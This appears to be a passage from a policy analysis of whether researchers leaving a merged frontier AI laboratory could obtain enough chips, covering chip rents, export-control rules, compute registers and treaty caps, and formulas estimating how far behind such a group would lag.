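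Chip rents also rose between January and October 2026, by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100, according to figures from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nebius now charges $4.50 an hour for an H100, so the earlier calculations at $2 are too low for anyone renting one today. At the Nebius price, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $18 million instead of $8 million, which most neolabs could still afford. The B300's price fell by nearly 6 per cent in the last week of November, which fits recent reports of cheaper chips, but one week is too short a period to establish a trend.

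Borrowing is easier for companies that already have customers. Nebius raised about $775 million in July against its installed chips and its customers' contracted payments. Elon Musk says SpaceX has secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres. A new group could offer lenders only the chips. Lenders were growing more cautious even with established firms, and the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, a large chip-renting company, approached 15 per cent in October.

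### Who has the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The laboratories mostly rent. Epoch estimates how much each of them uses by counting in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed:

| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
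|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's working stock at about 16 million, so a merger of all five would start with just under 40 per cent of it. DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's chips. If the merger also took the rest, its share would be about half of the world's stock. Epoch assumes that chips start work three months after they are sold, and a longer delay would raise the laboratories' share.

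Millions of chips would therefore remain outside the consolidated entity. At the speeds assumed above, 100,000 B300s are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 1.6 per cent of the working stock at the end of 2025. A departing group would need only a small share of the remaining chips, but someone would have to give up capacity that other customers also want.

Much of that capacity is already committed. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes, and Anthropic alone has signed about $900 billion of commitments. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as scarce, comparing renting one to buying drugs. SemiAnalysis helps laboratories find clusters, so it has some interest in saying this, but rents rose over the following months, which suggests that it was right.

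Owners of frontier compute will rent to competitors when the price is good, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google, so an outright refusal is unlikely while the chip market stays open. A group with money would more likely have to wait and pay a high price.

### A licence to train

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a licensing law that would require developers to get permission for any training run above a set number of operations. Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, a developer that offers a model in Europe trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its most serious risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. A departing group would have more obligations under these laws, but it would not need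 permission to start training.

Under Forethought's draft treaty for an international project, member countries would allow training above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the new model could not "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

Whether this would catch a departing group depends on how many chips the group had. Ten thousand Rubin chips would take most of a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, and a thousand would take too long to be useful. Every training run in the Epoch estimates quoted earlier is below that threshold, including Grok 4's at 5×10^26 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 used about a 170th of the permitted amount. So a group could build a model as strong as the best open ones, or somewhat stronger, without asking permission.

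The licence would not restrict the group's smaller experiments, and a fixed threshold allows more capable models as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^26 in two years. Forethought proposes letting the project change the threshold for this reason. The project would probably have to lower it every year, while members complained that the limit was interfering with their use of ordinary AI systems.

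### Checks on cloud customers

Because most developers rent their chips, the owners could be made responsible for knowing who uses them. The United States took a large step in this direction on 19 November 2026 with an export-control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies with a parent there, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

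The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chips' peak speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In a year of continuous use, 750 H100s would do about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, which is more than Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5. Repeating Grok 3's training run on the same chips would take about 42 years. A limit at this level would therefore prevent a group from training a frontier model but still let it train a good open one.

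National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how each foreign data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. It also says that chips already installed can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies.

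None of this would affect a departing group in California, London or Paris, unless it sold itself to a Chinese company or trained models for one. But the same checks would work just as well on such a group if the American government decided to treat it as it treats Chinese developers, because exporters and foreign data centres would already know what to ask.

The legal authority for that is doubtful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. A court might therefore strike down the rule even for foreign data centres. Applying export law to an American company renting chips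 in America would be harder still, because nothing crosses a border. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify foreign customers' identities, but it did not finish that rule before President Biden left office, and the rule would not have covered American customers.

To check domestic customers, then, the government would almost certainly need a new law. A law that merged the laboratories could include one.

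### A register of chips and a cap on holdings

A register would list every advanced chip with its owner and location. The United States has none. Some narrower reporting duties exist or are on the way:

- American-owned companies that receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil are exempt from the new licence requirement for those countries, but must report monthly, according to Katten.
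- Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.
- Exporters who want to sell H200s to China must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

A register could in principle include clusters of any size. New chips would be much easier to register than those already sold, because nearly all of them come from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which know their direct customers. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, and its *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" customers. A government could demand records that Epoch can't see, but it would still have to register an existing stock equivalent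 to 20 million H100s.

Even a complete register would not list the departing group if the group rented compute, because the entry would name the cloud company. Officials would also need the customer checks.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published in November 2025. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need 29 years to repeat Kimi K2.5's run. Every laboratory discussed so far would exceed the chip cap, including Prime Intellect, which used 512 H200s just to improve another developer's base model. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere, and the main run for Ai2's Olmo 3 was about that size.

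No government has adopted the MIRI draft, and it would do little unless both the United States and China joined. A group under its cap could also keep finding new methods, though it would not be allowed to use them at scale. By Barnett's count, about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s.

### How well the controls on China have worked

American restrictions on chip exports to China are the only large test of denying compute to determined buyers, and restricted chips have reached China from the start. In 2024, about two years after the H100 became off limits to Chinese buyers, a Chinese start-up founder estimated that the country had more than 100,000 of them, according to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*. Sellers advertised them openly. Small Chinese cloud companies also rented out servers with eight A100s, an older restricted chip,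 for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States.

That figure is one person's guess, and Epoch's published totals leave out smuggled chips because nobody can count them well. If it was right, there were as many smuggled H100s as in the first phase of xAI's Colossus. But they were spread among many owners, and no Chinese company is known to have trained a model on a cluster of that size. The controls seem to have let many chips through but partly prevented them from accumulating in one place, which matters more for a frontier training run.

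Renting compute abroad was a larger gap, because until November BIS had advised that its rules did not cover rented computing power. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute Chinese companies obtained this way.

Policy has also been unsteady, which could give some encouragement to a departing group hoping to wait out a ban. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed most of it. The US government has also allowed some H200 sales to China, capped at half of the processing performance the exporter ships to American customers.

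### What a merger does alone, and what it does with control of chips

If the government merged the laboratories and left the chip market alone, what the group could train would still depend on how much money it had. A merger might lower chip prices, because one buyer would replace five that now bid against each other. It could just as well raise them, because a project like Forethought's would need chips for its larger training runs, and governments might commit years ahead to buying large numbers of them.

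The table shows the most compute a group could use in a year under different limits, supposing that it put every chip into a single run:

| What limits the group | Chips | Compute in a year (FLOP) | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: $1 billion a year in an open market | about 10,500 B300s | 3.3×10^26 | Grok 3 |
| Law: a cap at the new export threshold | 750 H100s | 9.5×10^24 | Somewhat more than Kimi K2.5 |
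| Small hardware | 100 B300s | 3.2×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Law: MIRI's cap on unmonitored chips | 16 H100s | 2×10^23 | Less than half of Covenant-72B |

The 10^27 threshold in Forethought's draft would not affect even the richest group in the table. The draft's other terms might, because the right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership, so a group could be sure of getting them only by working in a member country. In Aschenbrenner's version, the project collects the chips itself, which leaves the group with small hardware whatever the legal threshold.

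The first and second rows differ by a factor of about 35, so a merger that came with chip controls would set the group back far more than one without them, and far more than the group's inside knowledge could plausibly make up for.

### Would investors and foreign hosts supply the group anyway?

Some departing researchers would try to rent compute in allied countries. Nebius has four data-centre sites in Britain and others in Finland and France, and it has signed deals with several young British AI labs, Tech.eu reported in October. The November rule does not ban American chips in allied countries, and a host there can rent them to any customer not on the restricted list. Investors have already put billions into neolabs without products, and they would find a team that had just left the consolidated entity more attractive than most of those labs.

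Governments may want such a team even more than investors do. Forethought lists ways in which countries left out of an American project might respond, such as building a joint programme of their own (an "Airbus for AGI") or buying as many chips as they can. It thinks these responses are unlikely today but would become more likely if leaders believed that AGI was close. A country that had bought the chips would need people who knew how to use them, and could offer the departing group the compute it needed. Setting up a cluster might not take long. Nvidia claims that a product due in early 2027 will let owners of a prepared site get one running in as little as 14 days instead of six months.

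A host would find it hard to avoid American suppliers. Of the five companies that make nearly all the chips, only Huawei is not American, and most of its chips stay in China. Under the new rule, BIS also claims authority over what a foreign data centre does with covered chips after the sale, even when a foreign company has built them into its own equipment. The Gulf states have the money to be hosts, but they need American licences to import advanced chips. If Washington put a departing group on its restricted list, Nebius would risk its supply of Nvidia chips and its contracts with Meta and Microsoft by hosting it. Few companies would take that risk for one start-up. A government might, but it would have to expect the same treatment for all its other data centres.

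David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, for example, is in London and has made Google Cloud its preferred supplier. If a merger included Google, the merged entity could control Ineffable's main source of compute without any new export rule.

A frontier cluster is also difficult to hide. A hundred thousand Rubin chips need about 390 megawatts, nearly nine times the capacity of Mistral's data centre near Paris, along with land, cooling and a grid connection. Epoch, which has no official powers, already estimates the laboratories' compute partly from their power capacity. A thousand chips need only about 4 megawatts, and inspectors could easily overlook a site that size among ordinary commercial buildings. Training over the internet would let a group spread its chips across many such sites, but the largest such runs are about a thousand times smaller than frontier ones.

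A determined American government could probably keep a departing group from assembling 100,000 leading chips, in most countries, for as long as American companies designed nearly all of the chips. It probably could not keep the group from getting a thousand without something close to the MIRI treaty. Controls on the larger cluster would also take time to put in place. BIS began restricting chip shipments to China in October 2022 and took four years to extend the rules to renting, so a group that left before the controls were ready might be able to buy compute freely for a few years. But it could not count on keeping what it had rented. The November rule gives data centres that already serve restricted companies 90 days to get a licence.

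## How far behind would the group be, and would the gap grow?

The lag of a departing group with a tenth of the leader's compute would change over time, because both sides would keep buying chips and finding better methods. A short formula converts the compute ratio into a rough lag in months, and changing the assumptions one at a time shows which ones determine whether the gap grows.

### From compute to months

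Suppose the leader and the group both multiply their compute by c each year, and both multiply the efficiency of their methods by a. Effective compute then grows by a factor of c × a a year on each side. The group reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown r-fold, which takes

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln(c × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the most cited estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold. With c = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a group with r = 10 is about 10 months behind. At r = 100 the lag is 20 months, and at r = 1,000 it is 31. The three- to fourfold shortage that Anthropic overcame in 2024 corresponds to five or six months.

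These lags hold only if the group's compute grows as fast as the leader's, which is a generous assumption. Mistral's final training runs grew about threefold in two and a half years. If the group's compute doesn't grow at all, r rises fivefold a year:

| Years after leaving | Compute ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 months |
| 1 | 50 | 17 months |
| 2 | 250 | 24 months |
| 3 | 1,250 | 32 months |

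The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that "lag" can mean two things. It can mean how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to reach today's best model. The two are equal when both sides grow at the same pace. For a group with fixed compute they are very different. At r = 10 the leader passed the group's level 10 months ago, but the group will need 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level, because it has to find the whole tenfold improvement in its methods:

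time to reach the leader's present level = ln r ÷ ln a

This is also how long the group would need to catch a leader that had stopped, 4.2 years at r = 100 and 6.3 years at r = 1,000.

A short pause would therefore do little for a group with fixed compute. Amodei has suggested 90 days as the longest wait between models. In that time the group's methods would improve by about 30 per cent, but it would need a tenfold improvement. A group whose compute was growing as fast as the leader's had been would nearly double its effective compute over the same 90 days and cut its lag by the length of the pause.

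### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from the 2024 study by Anson Ho and others that also produced the 22,000-fold total for 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models, assuming that methods improve at a steady exponential rate and are equally good in every laboratory at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the assumption about laboratories "clearly false". He adds that, according to the researcher Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The study covers only the main training run, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

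Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes trained in the same way by one developer, and they had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The central estimate of this factor varied from four to twenty depending on which Llama family they used, and the full range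 ran from one (no progress) to fifty.

Their scale can also be used to check the lag formula without splitting progress between chips and methods. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and a tenfold shortage of compute lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about eight months of progress. The lowest and highest values of k give six and ten months.

The highest estimates measure catching up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. For each score on Artificial Analysis's index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement shows it falling about 60-fold.

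Individual lines varied from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. The steepest line started with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score a week later with far less compute, although methods had not improved that much in a week. When the researcher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, according to MIRI's post. Commenters added that newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer. The researcher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

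Catching up is faster than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. But as Epoch AI notes, this kind of training, called distillation, reduces the resources needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher level reachable. The MIRI figures therefore fit a group chasing a leader that has stopped advancing and whose models it can still use, but they fit poorly if the consolidated entity keeps its models to itself.

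At the low end, Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithmic progress is about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed. Ho has raised his best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, because he now counts the later stages of training. He admits a steady tenfold rate looks strange, since it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a fairly similar model from six years earlier. He suspects that better training data explains much of the difference. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

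The table shows how long a group with fixed compute would need to catch a leader that had stopped:

| Source of estimate | Improvement per year | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 2024 study by Ho and others | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Rosetta Stone | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
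| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The lag behind a leader that keeps advancing is much less sensitive to how fast methods improve. With r = 10 and compute growing fivefold a year on both sides, the lag is 13 months if methods improve 1.6-fold a year and 7 months if they improve tenfold. Slower compute growth lengthens the lag. Ho wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled each year (c = 2) and methods improved threefold (a = 3), the lag at r = 10 would be 15 months.

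### Why the measured lag is shorter

Developers of open-weight models have done better than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu and MiniMax each spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, so the formula would put them at least 10 months behind. Yet Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by only four to six months in early 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

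By the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, and a seven-month lag to a nearly fivefold gap. Index scores give a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that scores rise about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute), so a tenfold shortage should lower a score by about 15 points. The measured gap was eight points, which corresponds to a 3.4-fold shortage. The slope may be too steep, because newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute. On these figures, developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute have somehow made up a factor of between two and four.

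Distillation could account for all of it, since Epoch guesses that it reduces the compute needed severalfold. Copying helps too. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. The formula gives a constant lag, but the actual lag grows after each advance and shrinks as others copy it.

Some of the discrepancy may also come from the tests. The best open models trailed by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, which is about what the formula predicts. If those benchmarks are the better guide, little of the discrepancy remains.

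A departing group would probably end up closer to 10 months behind than four if the consolidated entity stopped selling access to its best models. Inside knowledge would not shorten the 10 months, because the formula already assumes the group's methods are as good as the leader's. The formula also leaves out the time a new group needs to raise money, find chips, rewrite its code and train a model, which took xAI 23 months even with abundant funding.

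### If better methods need more compute

The formula assumes that a better method helps everyone equally, which Gundlach's experiments call into question. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is the square of training compute once both sides' methods are good enough. A group with a tenth of the leader's compute then has a hundredth of the leader's capability on that scale, and better methods don't help it.

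The lag in this case is ln r ÷ ln c, which is 17 months at r = 10 and 34 months at r = 100. The lag can't be longer than this for any group whose compute keeps growing fivefold a year, however much its methods depend on scale. At r = 10, the group would have the leader's current compute after 17 months, and its methods would be at least as good as the leader's are today, so it could build the leader's current model.

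A group with fixed compute has no such guarantee. In the extreme case, it never catches up, even with a leader that has stopped. In a milder case, where methods improve only 1.5-fold a year (the small-scale rate quoted earlier), the group would need 5.7 years to catch a stopped leader at r = 10 and 11.4 years at r = 100.

The group might do better than this if it looked for methods that suit small training runs. Cleaner text or better practice problems could also help a small run as much as a large one, though they cost money. Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells training data to AI labs, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

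### A leader whose models do the research

The comparison so far assumes that both sides improve their methods at the same rate, *a*. If the leader's models did much of its research and the group could not use models as good, *a* would be higher for the leader, and the gap would widen even if both sides' compute grew equally fast.

There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up the leaders' work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in spring 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Both companies have an interest in such results, and merging more code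 doesn't necessarily produce better models.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each extra index point would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that methods have improved roughly in proportion to research effort. By the slope used above, a 1 per cent improvement in methods adds about 0.065 index points, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

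They estimate that each one-point rise in the index actually increases productivity by 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the measured benefit of such tools was roughly zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. A 9 per cent gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a fourfold increase. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so 9 per cent probably is too, but they expect the effect to grow as models improve.

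Even below the threshold, the effect matters to a group that can't use the leader's models. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the group would be about 15 index points behind, which is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Its researchers would work with tools roughly as useful as those of early 2025. Today they could subscribe to the leader's products instead, but this is already getting harder. Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a June 2026 post by the economist Tyler Cowen, notes that the released version of Mythos "rather strictly" restricted questions about improving AI.

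The table shows what happens if compute grows fivefold a year on both sides, but the leader's methods improve tenfold a year and the group's only threefold:

| Years after leaving | Gap in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 10 months |
| 1 | 33-fold | 11 months |
| 2 | 111-fold | 14 months |
| 3 | 370-fold | 18 months |

The lag grows by only eight months in three years, while the gap in effective compute grows 37-fold. Each month of lag represents more progress when the leader is moving faster, so a lag that looks modest can mean a very large difference in what the two sides' models can do.

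A larger speed-up would be even harder to keep up with. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. If the leader made three years' progress every year and the group continued at its previous pace, the gap in effective compute would grow 225-fold each year.

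Several things could limit this. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, leaving the other parts to slow overall progress. If a piece of software already runs at half its theoretical best speed, AI can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which would open a gap once but not keep widening it. AI systems might also improve mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, in which case the leader would pull away only on those tasks. Ho suspects that limits on compute will prevent a runaway acceleration, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in methods within a single year.

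### Training a model without the chips to run it

A group could match the leader's best model and still do much less with it, because running many copies takes chips too. Cunningham and colleagues treat the amount of AI labour as

AI labour = K × e^(γ × index score)

where K is the compute available for running models and γ is the value of a better model relative to more copies. Their values for γ run from about 0.15 to 0.3, and come from a comparison of two older studies, so they are rough.

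On these values, having a tenth as many chips for running models reduces AI labour as much as having a model 8 to 15 index points worse. A group that spent $1 billion a year could rent about 10,500 B300s, roughly 1/45 of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Even if the group had an equally good model and divided its chips in the same way, its disadvantage in AI labour would be like having a model 13 to 25 points worse, compared with the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

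The handicaps in chips and model quality multiply, so a group with a tenth of the chips and a model 15 points weaker would have about 90 to 900 times less AI labour than the leader. If AI does a large share of research by then, the group would fall behind much faster than the formula suggests.

Models that are cheap to run, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, could recover part of this. But a method that saves compute in training doesn't always save compute when the model is used. MIRI's post compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much compute to train and did better on tests, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

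### Could the leader do without the people who left?

If the departures slowed the leader down, the group would have a better chance of catching up. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service. The blogger jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this renewed debate about how much control the government could exert over the laboratories. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution that the government could not nationalise the companies and run them effectively, and that the order would make it harder for them to hire foreigners, who make up a large part of their best staff.

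A reply that month argued the opposite, that a state could run seized laboratories without their staff. The state would have the chips, weights, code and data, and could use the models to develop their successors. If this were right, researchers would lose most of their bargaining power by leaving, and their departure would barely affect the gap.

This argument was probably wrong in June 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Large training runs go wrong in complicated ways, and the people who know how to rescue them would have left. The argument will get stronger if the models keep improving. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May that there was a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to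 build its own successor unaided.

A poorer group would struggle to catch even a leader whose methods had stopped improving. Suppose that leader kept increasing its training compute fivefold a year, while the group's methods improved threefold a year with no growth in compute. The group would fall further behind by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If its compute grew as fast as the leader's, the group would close a tenfold gap in 2.1 years.

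### Thresholds that don't move

For some purposes, what the group's models can do matters more than how far behind they are. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous even if the leader had a much better one. Ho warns that if methods improve quickly, amateurs may be able to afford to train equivalent models soon after the best models reach that level.

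The time to reach a fixed level follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train, about twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows at what size such an ability would appear. The table takes groups with the limits discussed earlier, supposes that each puts all its chips into one year-long run and never buys more, and gives the number of years before better methods bring that model within reach:

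| Group's limit | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 750 H100s | 11.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 B300s | 14.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 16 H100s | 21.0 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Cutting a group from 750 H100s to 16 reduces its compute by a factor of 47 but adds only one to four years to the wait, except at the slowest rate of progress. A cap on chips would therefore mostly delay the group, and the length of the delay depends on that rate, which researchers know very poorly. If the ability depends on scale in the way Gundlach's experiments suggest, the slowest column is the most relevant, and a small group might never develop the ability without more chips.

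The group wouldn't have to wait that long if somebody else released a model with the same ability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks. This doesn't prove him wrong, because the benchmarks weren't specifically about hacking, and AISI's tests of other Chinese models found cyber lags of four to seven months. But lags of that length are much shorter than most of the waits in the table, so as long as developers keep publishing strong models, a group with few chips would get a dangerous ability sooner by downloading a model that has it.

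Running such a model may cost very little. MIRI's post cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, and argues that for harmful tasks, whether a model can do them at all matters more than how much computing each one takes. A commenter replied that running costs still matter for the harder tasks that models are only now learning. The post also cites research by Gundlach and others, who found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 this year might cost between $100 and $400 in two years.
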